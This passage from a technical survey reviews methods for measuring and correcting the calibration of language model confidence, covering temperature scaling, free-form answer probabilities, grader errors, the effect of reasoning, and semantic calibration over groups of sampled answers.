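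Xiao and colleagues place these models in what they call the calibratable regime, where accuracy is below the highest level that a language model can reach with an ECE of exactly zero. A model in this regime can become calibrated without losing accuracy, but perfect calibration is impossible above that level, in the non-calibratable regime.

The second claim is true by definition, since a perfectly calibrated model above the boundary would move the boundary up. Nobody knows where the boundary lies for a real model, and Xiao and colleagues leave this as an open problem. High accuracy doesn't by itself rule out calibration. If we replace each top-answer confidence with the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, the top answer becomes calibrated and the model's choices stay the same, provided the share never falls below 1/K, where K is the number of answer options. Any conflict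 between accuracy and calibration must therefore come from limits on what the network can represent or what training can find.

The evidence for the conflict comes from harder training, which added a loss on the text of the questions and a penalty for miscalibration. Accuracy on the same sources rose from about 62% to between 83% and 85% for three of the models, and ECE was 0.09 to 0.10, higher than with the simpler training. But accuracy on ARC, a similar test, was about the same under both kinds of training, so the gain may have more to do with the dataset, such as overlap between training and test questions, than with a general limit on calibration.

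In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim for a model that needs no separate temperature for each task, because a temperature fitted on one dataset often does not suit another. The spread of temperatures that He and colleagues found supports this reasoning, as does a result for Olmo2, where a temperature fitted on other questions reduced ECE on ARC only from 0.133 to 0.116.

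A method published in August 2026 has two nested parts. The inner part fine-tunes the model with log loss after giving every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and added constant, as in vector scaling. The outer part adjusts those multipliers and constants to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions, without using their answers. Solving this exactly would require second derivatives of the loss, which take too much computation for a large model, so the method uses an approximation with only first derivatives.

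Jin and colleagues report good calibration on multiple-choice and free-form questions, with the clearest advantage on tasks outside the training data. However, raising entropy lowers confidence whether or not the model is overconfident. The outer objective does not measure whether confidence matches accuracy, so the inner log loss has to limit how far confidence falls. A sufficiently flexible model could also cancel the multipliers by rescaling its own logits, so the method probably depends on stopping fine-tuning before this happens.

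### Ranking right and wrong answers

A badly calibrated model's probabilities can still help identify its wrong answers. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh tested 15 chat models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (2024). All were miscalibrated, but the models that did well on the questions tended to give their wrong answers lower probabilities than their right ones. More accurate models separated right and wrong answers better, but accuracy had no correlation with calibration error. A small amount of labelled data was enough to choose a probability threshold below which a model should abstain.

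Temperature scaling adds little to a model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, because it leaves the order of the answers by confidence almost unchanged. Luo and colleagues nevertheless present better selection as a benefit of DACA. They discard answers below a fixed confidence, such as 0.9, and find that the rest are more accurate after scaling, because scaling lowers an overconfident model's confidence and fewer answers pass. Raising the threshold on the original probabilities would select nearly the same answers. Scaling does make the threshold interpretable, so a user who wants answers that are at least 90% likely to be right can set it to 0.9.

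Using the base model's confidence can change how answers are ranked, since two answers with the same confidence in the tuned model may have very different probabilities in the base model. Tan and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.147 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU using the base model's confidence, against 0.180 with DACA. The ECEs were only 0.01 apart, so the difference in Brier score would come mostly from better separation of right and wrong answers. But labelled temperature scaling, which should rank answers almost exactly as DACA does, scored 0.202 in the same test. Something besides the correction must have varied, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

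### Access, labels and new tasks

The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Labelled answers | Base model | Access to the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature | None | Not needed | Option probabilities |
| Temperature scaling | From a similar task | Not needed | Option probabilities |
| DACA | None | For fitting; another developer's can work | Option probabilities |
| Dual-Align | None | For fitting, including inner layers | All layers |
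| BaseCal, second run | None | For every answer | Text of the answer |
| BaseCal, linear map | None | For training; then only its output layer | Final internal state |
| Temperature per token | General instruction data | Not needed | Final internal state |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Thousands | Not needed | Weights |

Outsiders can rarely use the last five methods on a commercial model, because its developer usually keeps the weights and the base model private. Some services don't return token probabilities either, so users need alternatives such as asking the model to state its confidence in words.

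Methods that don't use labels avoid one problem when the task changes, because they are never fitted to the accuracy on a particular dataset. Tan and colleagues tested this on four sets of factual questions with free-form answers. When they fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B on one set and used it on another, ECE was on average 0.089 higher than with a temperature fitted on the second set. The linear map's ECE did not increase in the same test.

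Temperature scaling can still be the better choice on a new task. With training questions from the same set, its ECE on these four sets averaged 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the linear map. Adding the loss from transfer gives an estimated ECE of roughly 0.15 to 0.18 for a borrowed temperature, depending on how Tan and colleagues took the average, which is still slightly below the linear map's. Temperature scaling with labels from a related task can therefore give a lower ECE than a label-free method that transfers perfectly, at least when the base model is poorly calibrated on the new questions.

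## Why the tools fail on free-form answers

Expected calibration error needs a confidence for every answer and a verdict on whether the answer is right. Temperature scaling also needs a fixed set of logits, one for each possible answer. Lettered options meet these needs, but free-form answers lack four things that the classifier setting supplied:

- A classifier chooses from a finite list of labels that exclude one another. Free text has no such list, and different strings can give the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris".
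- Exactly one label is correct. A request to name a city on the Rhine has dozens of right answers, and a long answer can be partly right.
- Every label has one probability. A language model gives probabilities to tokens, so its probability for the answer Paris is a sum over every string that expresses it, and no software can list them all.
- A classifier makes one decision. A language model makes a decision at every token, taking the earlier ones as given. If it has wrongly written that someone was born in 1912, it will be nearly certain that the person turned 30 in 1942.

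### The probability of a written answer

The obvious measure of confidence in a written answer is the product of its token probabilities, which is the probability of that exact string. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a two-token answer gets about 0.90 and a twenty-token answer gets about 0.36. The lower value may only reflect probability spread over different wordings of the same fact. *Confidence over Time* (2026) describes this as a severe length bias, the same one that affects the scoring of full-text options.

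The product can still work for very short answers. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested vision-language models on OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures. They asked the models to answer in one or two words and use the most common name for a thing, which leaves little room for other wordings. Without reasoning, and with the product as confidence, InternVL3-9B had an ECE of 0.061. The other three models had ECEs between 0.20 and 0.35, so short answers alone do not ensure good calibration.

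The usual remedy, averaging the log-probability over the tokens, amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which *Functional Entropy* (2026) defines as

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L),

where L is the number of tokens. Twenty tokens at 0.95 then score 0.95, as do two. But this score is no longer the probability of any event. Suppose a model can write four different answers, each made of two tokens with a probability of 0.5. Each answer has a probability of 0.25, and the four add up to 1. Their geometric means are 0.5 each and add up to 2.

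The mean can also hide a low probability on the token that matters. If nineteen tokens of a sentence have a probability of 0.999 and the twentieth, a year, has 0.30, the sentence scores 0.94. A sentence with nineteen tokens at 0.99, including all its facts, and one unusual adjective at 0.01 scores only 0.79. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) warns that a single odd word can lower the score in this way. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) notes that dividing by length removes some of the bias, but scores for whole sequences remain poorly calibrated with output quality.

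### Temperature without a list of labels

Suppose a model can answer a question in four ways. Three are wordings of "Paris", with a probability of 0.2 each, and the fourth is "Rome", with 0.4. The first token decides which one it writes, and the rest of the text then follows with certainty. Dividing the logits by T gives these probabilities:

| T | Each wording of "Paris" | Paris in total | Rome |
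|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Raising T makes the probabilities of the four strings more equal. Three of them mean Paris, so the model's confidence in Paris rises towards a limit of 0.75. Lowering T favours the most probable string, "Rome", and when T is below about 0.63, Rome becomes the model's answer. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the strings, but the probability of an answer is now the sum of the probabilities of its strings. The order of these sums can change, so accuracy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

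It is also unclear whether T should be raised or lowered. Suppose the model's leading answer is right on only half of the questions like this one. Its confidence of 0.60 in Paris is then too high, and the usual remedy, a T above 1, would raise it further. A T of 0.63 would bring Paris down to 0.50, but Rome would then have the same probability. On another question, the leading answer may have one wording and its rivals several, so that raising T lowers confidence as usual, but the same T applies to both questions.

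Researchers can keep accuracy fixed by sampling the answers first and using the temperature only to rescore them. Xie and colleagues do this for free-form questions, using the average probability of an answer's tokens as its confidence. Llama 2 7B Chat therefore answered 59.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly under every correction. A single temperature reduced its ECE only from 0.221 to 0.187 on TriviaQA and from 0.507 to 0.492 on TruthfulQA. As on MMLU, a temperature fitted to every token of ordinary replies did little to calibrate the few tokens that contain an answer. Per-token temperatures, trained with the special loss, reduced ECE to 0.069 on TriviaQA and 0.197 on TruthfulQA.

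A single temperature can do better when it also changes which answers the model samples. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues fitted one temperature to each of three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, 2026). They sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. On short factual questions, the fitted temperature generally gave better calibration than fixed temperatures of 0.5 or 1, and than temperatures that varied by token.

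This evidence is compatible with the Paris example, which shows only that softening can backfire. Lamb and colleagues used prompts containing four or ten solved examples with short answers, so most answers probably had one dominant wording. In that case, temperature works much as it does in a classifier. But temperature also did more than rescale confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on SQuAD, where the model answers from a passage, one measure of AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.78, far more than temperature scaling usually changes it in a classifier.

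### Which answers count as right

Even if we could read the model's probabilities perfectly, we would still have to define accuracy, the other half of ECE. Suppose a model asked for a city on the Rhine answers Cologne, Basel, Bonn or Düsseldorf with a probability of 0.25 each. It is always right, but its confidence in any one answer is 0.25, so its ECE is 0.75 even though it is unsure only about which right answer to give.

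Long answers are harder still. Take biographies that make ten claims each, and suppose 90% of all the claims are true. The errors may be scattered independently over the biographies. Or they may come together, with 90% of the biographies entirely true and the rest entirely false, perhaps because the model has confused two people with the same name. The share of right answers then depends on the scoring rule:

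| What counts as right | Scattered errors | Errors that come together |
|---|---|---|
| Each true claim | 90% | 90% |
| A biography with at least eight true claims | 93% | 90% |
| A biography with ten true claims | 35% | 90% |

If the model's confidence is always 0.9 and its errors are scattered, its ECE is 0, 0.03 or 0.55, depending on the rule. Multiplying the confidences of the ten claims gives 0.35, which is the right confidence for a whole biography when errors are scattered but 0.55 too low when they occur together. Calculating confidence in the whole answer therefore requires knowing how the errors depend on each other, as well as having calibrated confidence in each claim.

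Scoring each claim avoids this calculation but requires a rule for counting claims. "Born in Warsaw in 1867" could be one claim or two. Adding ten obvious truths to each ten-claim biography would raise the share of true claims from 90% to 95% without making the model more reliable on the original ten. A model could also get a perfect score by writing two safe sentences and leaving out the rest. Each of these rules is valid but defines a different kind of calibration, so an ECE for long answers means little unless it is reported with the rule used to compute it.

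Calibration studies mostly avoid the problem. Lamb and colleagues study only short answers because these are clearly right or wrong, and they consider calibration less well defined for outputs that can be partly correct, such as summaries. Müller and colleagues study answers that run to thousands of tokens, but only for questions whose final answer is a letter or number that can be checked. They exclude methods that score individual claims.

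### Errors by the grader

A multiple-choice test needs only an answer key. For free text, a person or a program has to decide whether a response matches the reference answer, and any mistakes go straight into the ECE. If a share a of the answers is right, and the grader rejects a share f of the right ones and accepts a share g of the wrong ones, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g.

Suppose a model with confidence 0.80 is right 80% of the time. If the grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is 73%, so this perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE of 0.07. Grading more questions would not help, because the error is systematic. Fitting a temperature to these verdicts would make the model underconfident. A lenient grader can also hide overconfidence. If a model has confidence 0.90 and accuracy 80%, a grader that accepts every right answer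 and half of the wrong ones gives a measured accuracy of 90% and an ECE of zero.

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to mark answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When Chhikara had each model grade its own answers instead, the smaller models often misclassified them, and manual inspection confirmed the mistakes. The choice of grading rule can also shift the result. Lamb and colleagues sample up to four responses from the group of answers with the highest confidence and count the group as right if any sampled response is right. This makes grading less sensitive to phrasing but favours the model whenever a group mixes right and wrong answers.

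### Letter probabilities after reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before choosing a letter is an intermediate case. The options are fixed and one of them is correct, but the model no longer makes a single decision. Software reads the letter's probability after one sampled line of reasoning, r, while the model's overall probability for A is an average over all the lines it might have written:

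P(A | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(A | question, r).

Suppose 70% of these lines end in A and 30% in B, and each gives its own letter a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of A is about 0.7, but the readout is 0.99 every time. If the overall probabilities are calibrated, A is right on 70% of such questions and B on 30%. A single sampled answer is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so the readout is too high by 0.41. Temperature scaling could lower the 0.99, but it or any other rescaling of the readout would make the same change on a question where nearly every line ends in the same letter, because the readout there is also 0.99.

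A probability near 1 may be right after reasoning, for example when the model has produced a sound proof. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, from confidence afterwards, which estimates how likely its answer is to be correct. But reasoning that ends with "so the answer must be C" makes C the likely next letter whether or not the argument is sound. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) preregistered a comparison of token probabilities with the confidence that models state, but found that this effect biased the probabilities and reported the comparison only for transparency.

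Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, prompted seven models to answer MMLU questions directly and then to answer them after reasoning. The table gives the ECE for five of the models, over all questions and over those where the model chose the same letter both ways.

| Model | All: direct | All: after reasoning | Same letter: direct | Same letter: after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
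| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Over all questions, reasoning raised ECE for five of the seven models. The two exceptions were the OpenAI models, probably because their accuracy rose enough to offset the extra confidence. On questions where a model chose the same letter under both prompts, its accuracy was the same, and ECE rose for all seven models. Fu and colleagues stress that confidence increased more for wrong answers than for right ones. Some of that difference is expected, since confidence in right answers started closer to 1 and had less room to rise.

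Welch and colleagues compared two measures of confidence, the answer's probability after one line of reasoning and agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, a test of expert-level questions with single-token answers, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 38% to 46%. The ECE of its answer probability rose from 0.485 to 0.525, while the ECE of agreement fell from 0.528 to 0.336. A model that was always certain would have had an ECE of 0.62 at the lower accuracy and 0.54 at the higher, so the ECE of the answer probability rose from 78% to 97% of those values. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, reasoning raised the ECE of the answer probability in 13 and lowered the ECE of agreement in all 16.

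One experiment tested the cause on 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the model's reasoning mentioned its eventual answer, by blanking out those mentions. The answer's probability was scored on how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. Reasoning had reduced this score from 0.498 to 0.141. Blanking out the answer raised it back to 0.475, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The result is less clear for mathematics, where removing random tokens also did substantial damage, perhaps by breaking the argument.

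Only some reasoning models show this loss. Müller and colleagues found that letter probabilities collapsed onto one option in OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, but stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose reasoning weighs several options. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were calibrated about as well as base models, or better. Because the results differ more by developer than by model size or architecture, Müller and colleagues suspect the training methods, but they could not test this.

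A model's final probabilities can be too close to 1 to be useful. Reading the probabilities earlier partly solves this, and Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, read them after 95% of the reasoning on two datasets. But the answer may be settled well before that point, and the confidence then depends on where the researcher cuts off the reasoning.

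Agreement between samples avoids the problem of the single line, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning also harms calibration based on sampled answers, whereas Welch and colleagues report improvements. Part of the disagreement may come from the starting point. Nakkiran and colleagues compare reasoning with the short answers of well-calibrated base models, while Welch and colleagues start from instruction-tuned models whose agreement was already badly calibrated.

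Reasoning can even improve the calibration of the confidence that a model states in words. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The damage from reasoning therefore seems specific to the token probabilities of the final answer. Without reasoning, those probabilities can be a better signal than stated confidence. In four models that Kumaran tested, temperature-scaled option probabilities had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

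### Adding options to free-form questions

One possible workaround is to turn a free-form question into multiple choice by writing a few wrong answers for it. Chhikara tested this with nine models on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered every question freely, then chose among the right answer and three wrong ones that GPT-4o mini had written. The models stated their confidence as a number, so these ECEs are not comparable with those computed from the probabilities of answer letters.

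| Model and test | Accuracy: free | Accuracy: with options | ECE: free | ECE: with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, SimpleQA (hard) | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA (hard) | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ (moderate) | 56.2% | 81.4% | 0.315 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA (easier) | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |

The answer options probably improved GPT-4o mini's calibration on SimpleQA mostly by making the questions easier. If nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was roughly the sum of its accuracy and its ECE, or 0.83 without options and 0.79 with them. Its confidence therefore hardly changed, while its accuracy rose by 39 points. Guessing among the options whenever it did not know the answer would alone have raised its accuracy to about 31%. This explanation is simpler than Chhikara's, which compares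 the improvement to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

Good calibration on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on free-form answers. GPT-4o looks almost perfectly calibrated on SimpleQA when it is given answer options, but it is badly overconfident on the same questions without them.

The confidence also depends on which wrong answers the list contains. One of Chhikara's examples asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The right answer is Michio Sugeno, but a model answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence. Suppose another model gives Hinton a probability of 0.50, Sugeno 0.10, and three other people 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. If the options are Sugeno and those three, rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives Sugeno 0.50, so the model answers correctly. If Hinton replaces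 the person with 0.04, the model chooses Hinton with a confidence of 0.76, although its original probabilities haven't changed.

Outside a test, nobody can put the right answer on the list of options without already knowing it. The options could come from the model's own samples, but a model that answers 8.5% of questions correctly will often produce only wrong answers. Rescaling then divides all the probability among those wrong answers, so with four options the top one gets at least 0.25. Adding "none of the above" would help only if models used it well, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models were biased against it.

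Another conversion has the model write a free-form answer and then judge whether it is correct. *Know When You're Wrong* uses a yes-or-no version of the true/false format for this judgment, arguing that answer probabilities cannot serve as confidence when the range of possible outputs is so large. This restores a single decision between two exclusive labels without requiring a list of alternative answers.

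Asking the model whether its answer is correct does not restore calibration by itself. On TriviaQA without supporting passages, the five instruction-tuned models in that study had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86, so the probability of "Yes" helped separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but their ECEs ranged from 0.18 to 0.41. Because there are only two labels, temperature scaling works as it does in a classifier if there are graded answers to fit it on. For a biography, someone still has to decide whether "correct" refers to each claim or to the whole text.

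## Calibration over groups of answers with the same meaning

A free-form question has no list of labels, so researchers can sample many answers to it from a model, group those with the same meaning, and treat each group as a class. The probability of a class is its share of the answers. Researchers can then compute expected calibration error as they would for an image classifier. The largest class is the prediction, its share is the confidence, and the prediction is right if the class matches the reference answer.

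Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" 50 times. It writes "Canberra" 20 times, "It's Canberra" 15 times and "Sydney" 15 times. Grouping the answers by meaning gives two classes, with 35 and 15 answers, so the prediction is Canberra with a confidence of 0.70, although no single string has a share above 0.40. The model is semantically calibrated if the largest class is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 0.70, and likewise at every other confidence level.

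### Semantic entropy

The grouping step comes from research on detecting wrong answers. In 2023 Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar grouped sampled answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, given the question. They then computed the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy, which is high when the answers are spread over many meanings. Farquhar and colleagues continued this work in 2024, including a version that needs only the text of the answers. Lamb and colleagues point out that these studies tested how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, but did not test calibration.

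Semantic entropy is not the probability that an answer is right, so it cannot be calibrated as it stands. If two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 (in natural-log units). If one class has 0.80 and four others have 0.05 each, the entropy rises to 0.78, even though the leading answer is more probable. The largest class's share, however, can be compared directly with the share of right answers. A mistake that the model repeats every time cannot be detected from either number, because the entropy is 0 and the largest class's share is 1.

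### Calibration and the loss on whole answers

Nakkiran and colleagues, at Apple, describe the grouping as a function B that takes a question x and an answer z and returns one of K classes. The probability of class k is the total probability of all the strings in it:

π(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every z with B(x, z) = k.

B does not have to group answers by meaning. It could sort them by their first letter, and the theory would still apply.

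Their main theorem extends the argument about remapping confidence from single tokens to whole answers. It concerns reweightings that multiply the probability of every string in the largest class by exp(τ) and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. The number τ lies between −1 and 1 and can vary with the level of confidence. The theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes of B if and only if none of these reweightings lowers its expected log loss on whole answers.

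To see why, take all the questions on which the largest class has confidence c, and let a be the share on which it is right. The reweighting changes the expected loss by

log(1 − c + c × exp(τ)) − aτ.

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a. The expression is convex, so leaving the model unchanged is best exactly when c = a. If c is 0.70 and a is 0.60, the best τ is −0.44. This multiplies the probability of each string in the largest class by 0.64, and after rescaling the class total is 0.60. The strings within the class keep their relative probabilities.

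### Reweighting one token at a time

A language model can only carry out this reweighting through its next-token probabilities. It has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

1 − g + g × exp(τ)

and rescale, where g is the chance that an answer continuing with that token will end up in the largest class.

Suppose a model gives Paris a total probability of 0.70, but the calibrated probability is 0.60. The model's first token is "Paris" with probability 0.35, "Rome" with 0.15, or "The" with 0.50. Answers that begin with "The" end in Paris 70% of the time, so g is 1 for "Paris", 0 for "Rome" and 0.7 for "The". After multiplying and rescaling, the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. The probability of "The" is unchanged, so the model has to correct those answers later, when it chooses between "Paris" and "Rome" at the end of the sentence.

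The model therefore needs an estimate of g at every token, and an estimate of its overall confidence before the first one. Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can tell, before it starts writing, how its own answers will be distributed over the classes. It does not have to know which class is right. Their argument has three steps:

1. Calibration over the classes is equivalent to having no reweighting that lowers the loss. They prove this, along with a version for approximate calibration.
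2. Pretraining leaves no easily learned reweighting that would lower the loss. As with single tokens, this is an assumption.
3. If a model can estimate g, the reweighting is easy to learn. They prove only that a small circuit could compute the new token probabilities from the old ones and g. Gradient descent might still fail to find it.

The prediction covers only the confidence in the largest class. Calibrating the probabilities of all classes at once would involve far more reweightings, too many for a model to learn.

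### Base models, tuned models and reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level). Five solved examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1.

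Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered directly. They were about as well calibrated when answering in full sentences as in single words, although a sentence can be worded in many more ways. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error among base models. By contrast, Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with model size on multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

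Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the version trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. He et al. had found the same pattern in the probabilities Mistral 7B assigned to option letters.

Reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to each problem reach the right answer. The most common answer is then always right, but its confidence is only 0.60, so the calibration error is 0.40. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems.

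One explanation from the theory is that a model that needs to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer beforehand, so it can't adjust its confidence from the first token. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models. Given only a GSM8K question, each adapter had to predict the distribution of its model's final answers. Calibration error was low where these predictions were accurate. The predictions were poor and calibration error was high when models reasoned before answering, and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

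This test doesn't require reference answers, so it could indicate miscalibration before anyone has graded the model. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because most of the poorly predicted cases involve reasoning. Reasoning might make answers hard to predict and also harm calibration for an unrelated reason.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

Studies usually have another model group the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to reduce each sentence to a short answer and, for factual questions, to judge whether two short answers were equivalent. For mathematics, they mostly extracted the final answer with ordinary text processing.

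Lamb and colleagues grouped answers with an NLI model and checked the groups on 100 questions with ten answers each. Claude 4.5 judged the groups, and the researchers reviewed its decisions by hand. They found the grouping 94% accurate. Most errors were refusals placed in separate groups even though they expressed the same lack of knowledge. Before grouping, the researchers had to convert numbers to digits, because NLI models often miss that "20" and "twenty" are the same. They also had to standardise dates, because the models tend to treat nearby dates as equal.

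Mistakes in grouping can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "Paris, France" 30% of the time and "Lyon" 20% of the time, and that the city it favors is right on 80% of questions with this split. If the grouping separates the two forms of Paris, confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.50. A grader who accepts both forms still marks 80% of the answers correct, so the model looks underconfident by 0.30. Merging answers with different meanings raises confidence instead.

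Grouping and grading should therefore use the same standard of equivalence. Lamb and colleagues grouped answers with the NLI model but graded them mainly by overlap with the reference text. When they also graded Llama's TriviaQA answers with the NLI model, the two methods gave the same grade for 91% of the answers.

Even when answers are grouped without mistakes, the model's confidence depends on how fine the classes are. Asked when the Battle of Waterloo took place, a model might answer "18 June 1815" half the time, "16 June 1815" 30% of the time and "18 June 1814" 20% of the time. Its confidence is 0.50 if each date is a class and 0.80 if each year is. Both values are calibrated if the model gets the exact date right on half of such questions and the year right on 80% of them. The answer "June 1815" is harder to classify. "18 June 1815" implies it, but not vice versa, so a test that requires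 implication in both directions puts the two answers in different classes even though they are compatible.

Very coarse classes make calibration trivial. If every answer goes in one class, the model is right every time with confidence 1. If every string is its own class, the confidence applies to an exact wording, which few users care about. The theorem covers both cases, so a low semantic ECE means little without a description of the classes.

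Grouping by meaning does not help when a question has several right answers. If the question asks for a city on the Rhine, Cologne and Basel are both right but belong to different groups. Grouping helps even less with essays, since fifty essays on one topic would probably form 50 groups with a share of 0.02 each. A researcher could group the essays by their conclusion, but calibration would then apply only to the conclusion.

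Computer programs are more promising, since a tester can run them on the same inputs and group those that give the same outputs. But two programs that agree on every test may still differ on other inputs. A model may also be unable to predict what a long program will do before writing it, in which case the theory gives no reason to expect calibration. The main studies of semantic calibration tested neither essays nor programs.

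### Sample size and cost

Using the same samples to pick the largest class and to measure its share biases that share upwards. Suppose two classes each have a true probability of 0.50. The larger one's share averages 0.62 in ten samples and 0.56 in 50.

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this by selecting the largest class in one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. In the example, the average share is then 0.50. If the true probabilities are instead 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely answer will sometimes be the largest class in the first half, so the average falls a little below 0.55. The share in the second half is still an unbiased estimate of the selected answer's probability.

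They prove that the ECEs from both methods approach the same value as the number of samples grows, and they present the split method's lower ECE as an advantage. But anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence tends to lower its ECE. By their own analysis, the split method gives a lower but less accurate ECE on some moderately close questions. The choice made little difference in their experiments, where the split method reduced ECE by 0.006 to 0.020 with 50 samples per question.

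Fewer samples may be enough for many purposes. Lamb and colleagues tested one model with 5 to 25 samples and found that calibration improved with more samples, but only slightly beyond about 10.

Generating the answers takes most of the computation. Evaluating one model with 50 answers to each of 10,000 questions requires 500,000 answers. Comparing every pair of answers to a question takes 45 comparisons for ten answers and 1,225 for 50, but a much smaller model can do this. The extra computation would be harder to justify in a chat service, which would have to generate perhaps ten answers to attach a confidence to one.

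### Refitting a temperature

One can apply temperature scaling directly to the classes by raising each class's share of the samples to the power 1/T and rescaling. This would restore the guarantee that scaling never changes the prediction. But it could not correct the most confident predictions, because a class that contains all 50 samples has a share of 1 at every T. Log loss would also be infinite whenever the right answer was missing from the samples, so fitting T would require another loss, such as the Brier score.

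Neither Nakkiran and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues try this. Lamb and colleagues come closest, but they fit T to the tokens of the reference answers. They use the meaning classes only to choose between the fitted settings, based on their Brier scores on 2,000 validation questions.

The table shows their results when confidence is the share of ten samples that fall in the largest class. The ECEs use equal-count bins. Natural Questions is another set of factual questions, and SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains the answer.

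| Model | Test | ECE, better of T = 0.5 and T = 1 | Fitted T | ECE, fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.070 | 1.26 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.165 | 1.80 | 0.080 |
| Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 0.062 | 1.18 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.158 | 2.00 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 0.319 | 2.41 | 0.155 |
| Ministral 8B | Natural Questions | 0.087 | 1.70 | 0.055 |
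| Llama 3.1 8B | SQuAD | 0.042 | 1.38 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SQuAD | 0.050 | 1.75 | 0.058 |
| Ministral 8B | SQuAD | 0.060 | 1.09 | 0.104 |

Fitting a temperature reduced ECE substantially in five of the six cases where questions came without a passage. On SQuAD, where the models got about 95% right and had little miscalibration, fitting one made calibration slightly worse for two models and clearly worse for the third. The best T for Llama was 1.26 on one set of factual questions and 2.00 on another, so the best temperature can differ quite a lot even between similar tests.

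The paper's results for T = 0.5 and T = 1 may be swapped. Lowering T should worsen an overconfident model's calibration, yet the results labelled 0.5 are much better on both sets of factual questions. The table above gives the better of the two results, so a swap would not affect it.

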